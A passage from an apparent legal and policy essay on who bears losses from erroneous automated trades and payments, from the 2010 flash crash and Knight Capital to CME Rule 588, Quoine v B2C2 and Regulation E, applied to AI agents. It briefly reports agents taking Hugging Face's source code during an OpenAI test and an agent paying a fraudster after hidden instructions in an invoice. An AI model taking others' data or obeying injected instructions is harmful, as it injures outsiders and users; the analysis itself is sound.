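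The evidence comes from the firms' own accounts, and cancellation was one of several worries, so it is hard to know how much the fear of it contributed to the crash. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a rule designed to rescue sellers can increase their losses. The lower the price falls, the more likely the exchange is to cancel a purchase, so the less reason anyone has to buy. If buyers know the cut-off in advance, they can bid just above it with some confidence. In the example, a buyer who knew the cut-off was $16 could offer $17 and expect to keep the share.

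### The reforms of September 2010

In June 2010, the SEC (2010) announced proposals to limit the exchanges' freedom to choose a percentage, and it approved them on 10 September. The new thresholds depended on how many securities an event affected within five minutes or less. The table applies these thresholds to the $40 share and assumes that a buyer whose purchase is cancelled has to buy another share at $39.

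| Event | Threshold | Cut-off | Largest loss left with a seller | Largest reliance loss on a resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2010 | 60% | $16 | Just under $24 | Just under $23 |
| 20 or more securities | 30% | $28 | Just under $12 | Just under $11 |
| 5 to 19 securities | 10% | $36 | Just under $4 | Just under $3 |
| Fewer than 5 securities | 5% for a $40 share | $38 | Just under $2 | Just under $1 |

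A lower threshold reduces both kinds of loss per share. If the cut-off had been $36, the exchange would have cancelled both the purchase at $15 and the resale at $30, and the buyer in the middle would have broken even. But more people would have their trades cancelled. At a 30% threshold, the exchanges would have cancelled about 4,300 more sales of exchange-traded funds on 6 May.

Different rules applied to shares covered by the circuit breakers the SEC had approved in June 2010. The breakers stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Some trades could still take place before every exchange had stopped. The exchanges would cancel those that were at least 10%, 5% or 3% away from the price that had triggered the pause, again depending on the share's price. For a $40 share, a fall to $36 would trigger the pause, and the cut-off would be 5% below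 that, at $34.20. One commenter objected that this let trades stand across a much wider range of bad prices than before.

The new rules still let the exchanges choose the moment from which to take the reference price in an event involving 20 or more securities. Two commenters feared that this would bring back the old uncertainty, because traders who didn't know the reference price couldn't work out what price was 30% below it. BATS replied that the last sale is sometimes a poor reference, for instance when it is itself part of the error. Another commenter was concerned about manipulation, since a trader who expected the exchanges to cancel trades in 19 securities at the 10% threshold could cause an error in one more, which would raise the threshold to 30% for all of them.

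Four commenters wanted the exchanges to correct the price and let the trade stand. If the exchange changed the $15 price to $38, the seller would receive almost the full value. The buyer would still lose $8 after reselling at $30, so the correction would barely reduce the reliance loss. But the buyer would not suddenly owe a share in a market that might still be moving. The SEC did not take up this proposal in September, but promised to keep looking for ways to prevent bad trades.

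Another problem was that cancelling trades reduced the losses of the people who had made the mistakes. Bloomberg Law reports that Nasdaq, another exchange, settled cases with 20 firms in June 2010 over weak controls against mistaken orders and frivolous requests for cancellation. Each firm paid $10,000, a small sum for a trading firm. In November the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that catch apparently erroneous orders before they reach the market, and it approved a ban on stub quotes.

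### From cancelling to blocking

The first circuit breakers reacted to trades that had already happened, so a single mistaken trade could halt trading in a healthy share. Within months, this had happened to Intel, Citigroup, Cisco and others. Several commenters had argued for blocking bad prices before a trade took place, and one thought this would "virtually eliminate" clearly erroneous trades.

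The exchanges began using a plan known as limit up-limit down in 2013. An SEC order in the Federal Register (2024) describes the plan's purpose as preventing trades outside specified price bands, and traces it to the flash crash. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) explains how the bands work. A shared data feed calculates a share's average price over the previous five minutes and sets limits the same percentage above and below it. No exchange may carry out a trade beyond those limits. If the best offers stay at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses.

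For most of the day, the percentage is 5% for shares in the largest companies and 10% for most others priced above $3. If the $40 share has a 5% band, its limits are $38 and $42. The orders to sell at $17 and $15 cannot go through at those prices, so there is no sale to cancel and no buyer who could resell the share and suffer a reliance loss. In the terms used for AI monitors, the exchange has moved its check from after the action to before it, so this kind of error no longer has a detection window.

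Because the bands follow the average price, a share can still fall a long way in steps, with pauses between them. The bands also don't stop errors that leave the price looking normal. If a program mistakenly buys a million shares of the wrong company at the market price, every purchase may be inside the band.

Once the bands were in place, the exchanges had less need to cancel trades, and in October 2022 they made their cancellation rules permanent in a much narrower form. During normal trading hours, an exchange can review a trade if no price band applied to it, if a fault in the exchange's own systems let it through outside the bands, or if it took place after an official halt. In a few other cases, such as a newly issued share, the exchange can act if the reference price behind the band was plainly wrong. Otherwise a trade inside the bands is final. There are no bands before the market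 opens or after it closes, so the exchanges still use percentage thresholds then. These are twice the normal ones, at 20%, 10% or 6% depending on the share's price.

The permanent rules therefore leave small pricing losses with whoever made the trade. In return, everyone can usually tell when a trade is made whether it will stand. This arrangement depends on the bands being set at the right levels.

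### When the safeguard fails

On the evening of 23 January 2023, NYSE staff switched on the exchange's backup trading system for maintenance. When they had finished, they sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off, and left the backup running. An automated check reported a failure at about 11 pm. Staff attributed this to unfinished maintenance and marked the problem as resolved without investigating further or asking a supervisor. OpenAI's staff similarly found a reason not to act on their alert of 27 June.

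The main system started just after midnight. For the next hour and a half, the backup was running too, and it sent out quotes with a price of zero for 2,824 of the 3,421 securities listed on the exchange. Staff noticed that both systems were running and shut down the backup at 1:48 am, but they did not know about the zero quotes. The quotes left a false record that those securities had already had their opening auctions, which collect orders and find a single fair price to start the day. When the market opened at 9:30, the main system skipped the auctions and matched whatever orders it had.

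The bands made things worse because the first trade of the day on NYSE normally sets a share's first price band, and without an auction some of these trades were at very odd prices. If a $40 share opens at $30, for example, a 5% band runs from $28.50 to $31.50 and blocks trades at the correct price. Trading in 84 securities paused almost at once. BNN Bloomberg's *NYSE fined US$9 million by SEC over glitch that disrupted stock market* (2026) describes wild swings in the shares of some of the best-known American companies.

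The SEC order gives the exchange's response minute by minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:30 am | Trading starts without auctions in 2,824 securities |
| 9:47 | Staff conclude that all systems have been working normally |
| 9:48 | NYSE tells the market that all systems are operational |
| 9:50 | An SEC official calls; NYSE blames the pauses on a client's orders |
| 10:09 | Staff discover that some auctions did not take place |
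| 10:21 | NYSE tells its members about the problem |
| 10:53 | Staff still do not know how many securities are affected |

The exchange took 39 minutes to discover the cause and another 12 to tell its members. The usual 30 minutes to request cancellation of a 9:30 trade had run out by 10:00, when the latest official word was that nothing was wrong. Such a deadline is fair only if traders can discover the error in time. The exchange's power to start a review itself is therefore an important protection when the exchange caused the error and has misinformed the people who would otherwise complain.

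NYSE's failure led to the cancellation of more than 4,000 trades. NYSE also paid over $5.77 million to member firms that claimed trading losses. Investors who are not members trade through brokers, so they had to rely on their brokers to pass on any of this money. In March 2026, NYSE agreed to pay a $9 million penalty, which goes to the US Treasury. It accepted the SEC's authority over it but neither admitted nor denied the agency's other findings. NYSE also agreed not to use the penalty to reduce any damages that investors might win in court over the same events.

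The SEC faulted NYSE for having no written procedure to check whether the auctions had happened. NYSE staff could see that each security was open for trading and assumed the auctions had already taken place. NYSE now checks directly whether the auctions happened. It also requires a second person to approve before anyone can mark a failed system check as resolved.

On 3 June 2024, the fault was in a data feed that NYSE and other exchanges oversee together. It miscalculated the price bands, possibly because of a new version of the software, and this paused trading in about 40 securities listed on NYSE and its sister exchanges. Class A shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, appeared to have traded at $185.10, after closing above $620,000 on the previous trading day.

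NYSE cancelled the Berkshire trades at or below $603,718.30 and allowed no appeal. That cut-off is 3% below $622,390, so the exchange seems to have applied its usual threshold for shares priced above $50. The cancellations reversed the sellers' losses. But while trading was paused, customers of the broker Interactive Brokers saw the false price and placed orders to buy at whatever price was available, apparently expecting to pay about $185 a share. When trading resumed, some paid more than $740,000.

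The customers could have protected themselves by setting a maximum price. NYSE refused to cancel their purchases, even though a fault in the market's own safeguard had caused the pause and the false price that led them to buy. Interactive Brokers took over many of the positions from its customers and reported a loss of about $48 million, more than eight times what NYSE had paid all its members after the 2023 failure.

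## Trades that stand: making the party in error pay

When an exchange lets a mistaken trade stand, the loss stays with whoever sent the order. This avoids the losses that the 2010 cancellations caused for those who had already acted on the cancelled trades. It also gives firms that trade by computer a strong reason to catch their own errors.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders to the exchanges. The SEC's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces the fault to Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

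Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Power Peg, code that had once done part of this work, counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked afterwards. In July 2012 the firm installed new software that reused Power Peg's old switch, but a technician copied the software to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, so when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg and kept trading after each order was filled.

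In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the router kept running.

The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trades in about 140 companies' shares and cancelled trades in only six, probably because an error affecting 20 or more securities had to move a share's price by at least 30% for trades to be cancelled. Harley-Davidson's shares, for example, fell by 12%. Schapiro, who still chaired the SEC, said that clear rules on which trades to cancel had given the market certainty, according to CMS's *SEC* (2012). Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that the agency had no concrete plan to change those rules after the incident.

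Cancelling all 4 million trades would have rescued Knight at the expense of anyone who had already resold the shares. But letting them stand did not protect everyone else. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. An investor who bought at an inflated price from someone other than Knight had made no mistake that an exchange could correct, and so bore the loss.

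### Ninety-seven emails before the opening

At 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems began sending automatic emails about a "Power Peg disabled" error. A group of staff had received 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the whole incident by making them part of its monitoring. OpenAI's staff at least investigated their alert of 27 June 2026 before they let the test continue.

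Knight's main monitor showed the firm's trades only after they had taken place. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the firm could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router. The monitor sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

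Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then began running Power Peg too, which increased the loss.

The SEC's 2010 rule, which had applied to Knight since 2011, required controls to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed the firm's financial limits. Knight had a price check, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, such as the 212. In the first case under the rule, Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013), which was less than 3% of its trading loss.

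The prospect of a trading loss should have been the stronger deterrent, but Knight still did not have a second person check the installation. It had also had a recent warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because staff had mistakenly left test data in a system that went on to quote real prices. Knight repaired that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. The case suggests that a company can bear the full cost of a rare failure and still not prepare for it, which is an argument for requiring particular controls as well as imposing liability. It doesn't show that liability has no effect on care, because it is only one firm's failure and firms whose checks work don't appear in SEC orders.

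### CME Rule 588: adjust the price, then send the bill

CME Group owns the Chicago futures exchange that cancelled no trades on the day of the flash crash. Rule 588 of its *Trading Qualifications and Practices*, part of its current rulebook, sets out a more elaborate way of dealing with errors. A trader who wants a trade reviewed must phone the exchange within eight minutes of making it. The exchange can also start a review itself.

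Staff first estimate the contract's fair value at the time of the trade, using evidence such as the last price and the prices of related contracts. They then check whether the disputed price was inside the non-reviewable range, a band around the fair value. If it was, the trade stands. Otherwise, they normally move the price to the nearer edge of the band, though they may cancel the trade instead when the error involves several parties, prices or contracts.

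Suppose a contract has a fair value of $1,000 and a band of $20 on either side, and a faulty program sells it for $900. The exchange changes the price to $980. The program's owner now loses $20 instead of $100, and the buyer still gets a slight bargain.

If the buyer resold the contract for $985 before hearing of the change, the buyer still makes $5 after the adjustment. If the exchange had instead cancelled the $900 purchase, and a replacement cost $1,010 by then, the buyer would have a reliance loss of $25. CME made adjustment the main remedy in October 2009 to avoid such losses, according to CME Group's *Trade Cancellations and Price Adjustments on CME Globex* (2009). Moving the price only to the edge of the band also protects the buyer, who cannot lose money after reselling at any price inside the band as long as the fair value has not changed.

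Part E of the rule covers the reliance losses that remain. The party whose order led to the adjustment or cancellation must pay the realised losses of the people whose trades the exchange changed. These people don't have to prove that the party was careless, so part E is a form of strict liability. The buyer who lost $25 could claim it from the owner of the faulty program. The profit the buyer had hoped to make from the $900 price is probably not a realised loss.

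Claimants also get nothing for losses that reasonable action would have avoided. If a replacement cost $990 when the buyer learned of the cancellation, and the buyer waited until it cost $1,010, the claim would probably shrink from $25 to $5. Under such a rule, the buyer who lost $9 on the $40 share in 2010 would have had a similar claim against the investor who sold at $15, whose order led to the cancellation, but not against the company whose $4.1 billion of selling had helped to start the crash.

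The deadlines are short:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Ask the exchange to review a trade | 8 minutes from the trade |
| Send the exchange a claim for losses | 5 business days from the event |
| Party in error admits or denies the claim | 10 business days from receiving it |
| Party in error pays what it has admitted | 10 business days |
| Claimant takes a denied claim to arbitration | 10 business days from notice of the denial |

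If the party in error fails to reply or pay on time, that counts as a denial, so it cannot stall by staying silent. It also owes the exchange a $1,000 fee for each occurrence.

Until October 2009, the party in error owed at most $500,000 for a single incident. The old wording, which appears in CME Group's *Amendments to CME/CBOT/NYMEX Rules 588, 600, 621 and 622* (2009), reduced all claims in proportion if they totaled more than that. People who had lost $2 million between them would have received 25 cents for each dollar. The old rule also excused the party in error from most losses caused by price adjustments. CME removed the cap because the innocent party's possible loss had no limit, which made the cap "inequitable".

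In July 2011, CME barred traders who had made an error inside the non-reviewable range from taking their losses to arbitration. CME Group's *Revisions to Rule 588.E* (2011) justifies the ban on the grounds that trades at reasonable prices should be certain and that traders should answer for their own orders. The current rulebook keeps the ban and has no cap on claims under part E. But it lets the exchange adjust or cancel any trade that it believes could harm the integrity of the market, so even a trade inside the non-reviewable range may not stand.

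CME does not apply its argument against caps to itself. Its rules cap the total that it and two sister exchanges will pay for most failures of their systems and staff at $200,000 a month. If claims exceed that sum, each claimant receives a proportionate share, as under the cap that CME called inequitable. The limit is $5 million for orders that a malfunction at the exchange created or altered. A trader who loses $1 million through another trader's error can claim all of it, but one who loses the same amount because the exchange's systems fail may get $200,000 or less. Without a cap, an exchange might face claims large enough to close it, which would hurt all its users. But the cap leaves traders to bear most of the losses caused by the exchange, the one party whose systems they cannot avoid using.

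### Quoine and B2C2: two programs and an absurd price

CME's rulebook specifies in advance who pays for an error. The cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had no such rule when its systems failed in April 2017. The Singapore Court of Appeal gave the final ruling on liability almost three years later in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which also explains how the failure developed.

Quoine's own program placed about 98% of the standing offers that kept trading active on its platform. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped making new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. It sent no warning because its alerts were turned off. Over the next six days, other traders used up the existing offers.

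Because the market was nearly empty on 19 April, Quoine's software flagged two customers who had borrowed ether and might be unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2, a trading firm, had set its program to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each when it had too little market data to work out a price. The normal price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, the two customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12. One of them owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the software had sold 3,000 on that customer's behalf.

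Quoine discovered the trades the next day, cancelled them and took the bitcoin back out of B2C2's account. B2C2 sued and won. Quoine's terms told users that a completed order was "irreversible", and the court held that this bound Quoine too. Quoine pointed to a statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that this was not part of the contract because Quoine had posted it without telling users that their contract had changed. In any case, the court thought those words covered prices that the system had miscalculated, whereas both programs had traded at exactly the prices their instructions produced.

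Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. These rules were hard to apply because no human on either side knew about the trades when they happened.

The court looked instead at what the programmer knew, because both programs were deterministic. They always gave the same output for the same input, so their behaviour followed from choices people had already made. The judges asked whether B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew or should have known that only someone acting by mistake would ever accept an offer at 10 bitcoin, and whether he meant to profit from such a mistake. They considered everything he knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. A programmer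 who learns of the other side's error during that time, and lets the program run to exploit it, cannot rely on having been innocent at the start.

The trial judge found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen learned of Quoine's failure only after the trades. Four of the five appeal judges accepted these findings. They also held that the customers had wrongly assumed Quoine's platform would work, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

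The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. Mance asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the facts. Boonen had answered that for B2C2 at 6:15 the next morning by emailing Quoine to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown". B2C2 had not relied on the trades, and nobody else had acquired the bitcoin, so cancelling the trades would have taken away only a windfall. Mance accepted that a court might have to let the trades stand if B2C2's program had already resold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer.

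The majority's approach gives traders more certainty, and it makes an exchange pay for going six days without noticing that its main program has stopped working. But Quoine would have had a strong reason to fix its warnings even if it had to repay only real losses. Giving B2C2 about 250 times the market price adds little to that incentive. A term like Rule 588 would have produced a more sensible result, because Quoine could have moved the price close to 0.04 bitcoin and paid for any reliance losses. But as the majority pointed out, the parties had not bargained for any right to review the trades their programs made.

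The majority's test will be harder to apply to AI agents. An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same message on different occasions, and its developer does not choose each offer in advance, so a court may learn nothing about a particular deal from what the developer had in mind. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for programs that "could therefore be said to have a mind of" their own. Mance's question is easier to apply to AI agents because it doesn't depend on how a program reached its decision.

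The majority's test may also favor deployers without monitors. If a deployer's monitor reports that another company's agent is selling goods at absurd prices, and the deployer lets its own agent keep buying, it risks losing the later purchases, while a deployer with no monitor might keep them all. The court limited this advantage by treating deliberate blindness to the obvious as knowledge, but a company that never thought to look might still benefit.

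### What these rules would need to work for AI

Letting a deal stand works well when an agent makes a bad bargain for its own deployer. If a company's purchasing agent pays $100 for a part worth $60, the company bears the $40 loss, and it is also best able to correct the agent. When an agent takes something from an outsider, leaving matters as they are leaves the loss with the outsider instead of the deployer. Hugging Face received nothing for its source code, so it bore the loss unless some rule required OpenAI to pay. Part E is therefore a better model for such cases than the rule that left Knight with its unwanted shares.

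Part E depends on a market price. CME can determine what a contract was worth at a given minute and use that figure to decide which trades were errors and how much the victims lost. The wrong refunds in the marketplace example are almost as easy to value, because each is a sum of money. Stolen source code and a private email that reached the wrong person have no comparable price. Claimants could still recover expenses such as the costs of replacing passwords, but someone would have to judge how much of that spending was reasonable.

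The victim also has to know quickly whom to claim from. CME can trace the connection that each order comes through. If CME's limit of five business days had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, counting from the last recorded theft on 13 July, it would have expired on 20 July, the day OpenAI told Hugging Face whose agents were responsible. Services Australia would have missed the deadline by nearly 11 weeks. A similar limit for AI incidents would have to start when the victim is notified. Otherwise, a company could escape claims by taking a week or two to investigate before telling anyone.

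Finally, the party in error must be able to pay. Knight came close to failing. The next day, Popper (2012) reported an estimated loss of $440 million. The firm said its capital had been "severely impacted", and it was looking for new financing. Within a year it had merged with another trading firm. If the router had run for much longer, Knight might have been unable to pay for the shares it had bought.

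CME reduces this danger by requiring a clearing member to guarantee every connection to its trading system. A clearing member is a firm that settles trades, and as guarantor it accepts financial responsibility for everything that comes through the connection. It therefore has a reason to check a customer's controls before letting the customer's program trade. But anyone can give an AI agent a payment card and internet access without finding a guarantor, and a small deployer may be unable to pay for even an hour of its agent's mistakes.

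## Reversing what an AI agent paid for or did

A trader on CME has eight minutes to complain about a trade. Bank customers have days or months to complain about a payment, and under several payment laws they bear more of the loss if they take longer. These laws could almost serve as a rule for dividing losses that occur during the detection window. But legislators wrote them with thieves and forgers in mind, and lawyers disagree about how they apply when an AI agent pays the wrong people with a login that the account holder gave it.

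### Regulation E: $50, $500 or more

In the United States, Regulation E limits a consumer's losses when someone takes money electronically from a bank account without permission. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning of the loss pays at most $50. Reporting later raises the maximum to $500. If a consumer doesn't report an unauthorised payment within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, the consumer must bear any further losses between the end of the 60 days and the report.

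Suppose an agent has the login to its user's bank account and makes a wrong $300 payment every day from Monday 1 June. The user notices on the first day but puts off calling the bank, which sends a monthly statement on 30 June. The table shows the user's share of the loss under three assumptions about the payments.

| User tells the bank on the evening of | Wrong payments so far | User's share if the login counts as stolen | User's share if the payments are unauthorised but involve no card or login | User's share if the payments count as authorised |
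|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 June | $600 | $50 | $0 | $600 |
| Wednesday 3 June | $900 | $50 | $0 | $900 |
| Thursday 4 June | $1,200 | $350 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Friday 5 June | $1,500 | $500 | $0 | $1,500 |
| 29 August | $27,000 | $500 | $0 | $27,000 |
| 8 September | $30,000 | $3,500 | $3,000 | $30,000 |

The two business days exclude the day the user learns of the problem, so they end at midnight on Wednesday. A user who calls on Thursday owes $50 for the first three payments and all $300 of the fourth. By Friday the sum would be $650, but the $500 limit applies. The 60 days end on 29 August, and the user pays for all ten payments after that. The fourth column reflects an official comment that the $50 and $500 levels don't apply to payments made without a card, password or similar means of access.

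The bank has to prove that the later payments would not have happened if the user had reported in time. That should be easy when cancelling a login would have stopped those payments.

The first deadline runs from the day the user finds out. A user who noticed nothing until 10 July and called the next day would owe $50 out of $12,300. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, the consumer finance regulator's official guidance, says that a statement listing the payments may be evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that the customer knew about them. Carelessness doesn't raise the limits, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. Regulation E therefore increases liability for users who notice a problem and don't report it, but gives users little reason to look for one during the first three months in this example.

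The bank's own monitoring may also limit the user's share of the loss. The bank may count as notified once it knows of circumstances that make it reasonable to suspect an unauthorised payment. If its fraud monitor flagged the $300 payments on 3 June and staff understood the alarm, the user's share could stop growing that day.

### Forged cheques and tricked payments

Under American law, a bank that pays a forged cheque normally has to put the money back, because the customer never ordered the payment. But under section 4-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with some variations, customers must check their statements reasonably promptly. If a customer doesn't, and the same person forges more cheques, the customer can lose the right to recover the money paid on the later ones. The bank remains responsible for cheques it paid before the customer had a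 reasonable time, of no more than 30 days, to read the statement and report the first forgery.

Suppose a bookkeeper forges one $300 cheque a day from 1 June, the bank sends the statement on 30 June, and the employer reports the fraud on 8 September. If the employer gets the full 30 days, the bank bears the first 60 cheques, worth $18,000, and the employer bears the other 40, worth $12,000. Under Regulation E, a consumer with the same total loss would bear at most $3,500.

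The employer can shift some of the $12,000 back to the bank by proving that the bank was careless in paying the cheques and that this contributed substantially to the loss. The employer and the bank then split the $12,000 according to how much each contributed to the loss. If a court set the bank's share at a quarter, the bank would pay another $3,000. A customer who waits more than a year after receiving a statement to report the forgeries on it loses the claim for them, however careless the bank was.

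An agent that repeats an error is much like the bookkeeper, because a customer who catches the first wrong payment can prevent the rest. But Section 4-406 covers only cheques and similar documents. Electronic payments by businesses fall under Article 4A of the Code, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin. If a bank and its business customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A company whose agent logs in correctly and pays the wrong supplier therefore has little chance of recovering the money from its bank.

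Since October 2024, banks in the United Kingdom have had to reimburse customers who are tricked by a fraudster into sending a payment. The victim's bank repays the customer and then collects half the cost from the bank that received the money. When the scheme began, it covered up to £85,000 per claim, and the victim's bank could deduct up to £100. The receiving bank is the one that can notice a new account collecting money from strangers, and it had much less reason to look for such accounts before the scheme.

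*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, applies these rules to the example of a very small business that lets an agent pay invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent pays it. If the invoice is for £900 and the scheme applies, the business gets back at least £800, and the sending and receiving banks each bear half of the reimbursement.

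The scheme may not apply. It covers consumers, charities and very small businesses, so this victim qualifies, but the rules define the fraud as one that deceives or manipulates the customer, and here the fraudster deceived only the software. The other route to a refund covers payments the customer did not consent to. British law lets customers consent in advance, and the bank can argue that the business did so when it set up the agent. As RUSI points out, permission to pay known suppliers using verified bank details is narrower than permission to choose whom to pay, and the rules don't specify which of these a customer gives. Neither route covers an agent's own mistake, since there is no fraudster and the customer did authorise the agent to pay.

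### Whether the user authorised the payments

The right-hand column of the table probably describes most errors by AI agents under American law. Under CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives a card or password to someone such as a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission given, until the bank learns that the person may no longer make payments. Goodwin applies the same reasoning to AI agents and calls the question of liability between user and bank "largely settled", unless the bank broke its own security procedures. On this view, the detection window on the user's account ends only when the user tells the bank, even if the user has already told the agent to stop paying.

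The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper by a trade group of retail banks, leaves open whether letting an agent into an account counts as handing over a card or password. It also raises the question of what happens if someone hijacks the agent. The bank must prove that a payment was authorised, so any uncertainty favours the customer.

Part of the difficulty is the word "person". The legal database Lexaris reproduces the definitions, which describe an unauthorised payment as one that a person other than the consumer makes without actual authority and that doesn't benefit the consumer. They exclude payments by a person to whom the consumer gave access. A person can be a human or an organisation but not an AI agent, so a user could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply to software. The bank would still win, because if the agent is only a tool, the user made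 the payment, and if the company providing the agent made it, the user gave that company access.

Users have a better case when a criminal is involved. A payment is unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the card or password from the consumer by fraud. A criminal who tricks an agent into revealing a password, and then uses it, looks much like an ordinary thief. But if the criminal tricks the agent into paying a false invoice, the criminal never holds the password, and the agent pays with access the user chose to give it. The user could therefore recover the money in the first case but not in the second, even if the losses were the same.

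In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026), a lawyer for banks, warns them that they may end up covering agents' mistakes. The example is an agent that uses a debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets. Regulation E requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers, and a customer might claim that this was one. That argument seems weak, because the bank paid exactly the amount the agent requested. A customer who instead called the purchase unauthorised would have to show that they received no benefit from it, which would be harder if they had eaten some of the food.

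Credit cards give users more ways to reverse a payment. US law limits liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, although a payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had even apparent authority. Goodwin thinks a payment by an agent that exceeds its instructions arguably counts as authorised for this reason. A cardholder can also dispute a purchase because the goods were not accepted or did not arrive as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss, even if it did exactly what the agent asked and could not have spotted the error.

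Many banks are acting before courts decide who is liable. By mid-October 2026, Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase had all moved to restrict agents' access to accounts (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, at least until it has worked out who is liable. In November, Citi changed its terms so that anything an outside agent does counts as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent, according to a Korean news report (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*). PNC and Citizens changed their terms too.

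These terms may achieve less than they appear to. No agreement can make a consumer pay more for an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows. If the law treats payments by a hacked agent as unauthorised, a customer who reports the theft of a password in time owes no more than $50, whatever Citi's terms say. If the law treats them as authorised, the terms add little. They may mainly discourage customers from making claims. Regulators are taking a closer look at such policies, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

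A user who can't recover the money from the bank might turn to the company that provides the agent. Goodwin considers this dispute unresolved and expects it to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Its example is an agent that books a flight meeting every stated requirement but leaving only one hour to clear customs and check bags in again during a connection. The user never mentioned connection times, but wouldn't knowingly have bought that ticket. Records will often decide such cases, but PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

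When the loss is small, a user's claim against the provider is rarely worth pursuing. The Consumer Bankers Association reports that participants at its 2025 symposium doubted that many consumers would sue, because legal fees are high and most online providers' terms rule out class actions. A user who loses $1,500 in a week may therefore find that suing isn't worthwhile.

### Errors made with someone else's agent

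Even if the money could be recovered, the purchase might still be binding. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It recognises contracts between two "electronic agents" (programs that act without a person reviewing each step), even if no human knew of the deal. Section 10 allows parties to undo some mistakes.

The main right to cancel belongs to an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent. Say a shopper means to order 10 lamps from a store's chatbot but types 100, and the chatbot places the order at once. The shopper can cancel if the chatbot gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, such as a page for confirming the order. After learning of the mistake, the shopper must promptly tell the store that the order was unintended and take reasonable steps to return the lamps. The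 shopper must also not have used the lamps or benefited from them. The store can't remove this right in its terms.

The conditions assign the loss sensibly. Adding a confirmation page costs the store very little, and a store that doesn't add one has to accept returns. The shopper learns of the error first and has a reason to report it quickly. Section 10 sets no fixed deadline, but a shopper who says nothing for a month after the lamps arrive has probably lost the right to cancel.

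This rule seems to protect the wrong side when the shopper uses an AI agent. It covers errors that the individual makes, and if the shopper's agent turns 10 into 100, the individual has made no error. A court could treat the agent's error as the shopper's, since the agent acts for the shopper, but that would stretch the wording. The store could also argue that it offered a confirmation page and the agent clicked through it. Companies can't use this rule because it applies only to individuals.

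Section 10 has another rule that companies can use. If two parties agree on a procedure for catching errors in their electronic messages and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it too. Suppose a hotel and a laundry agree that their systems will confirm any order above 500 sheets, and a transmission fault turns the hotel's order for 300 into 3,000. If the hotel followed the procedure but the laundry's system skipped the confirmation, the hotel can refuse the order and the laundry bears the loss. For errors outside both rules, the parties have to rely on their contract and the ordinary law of mistake, which did not help Quoine.

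### A general undo button

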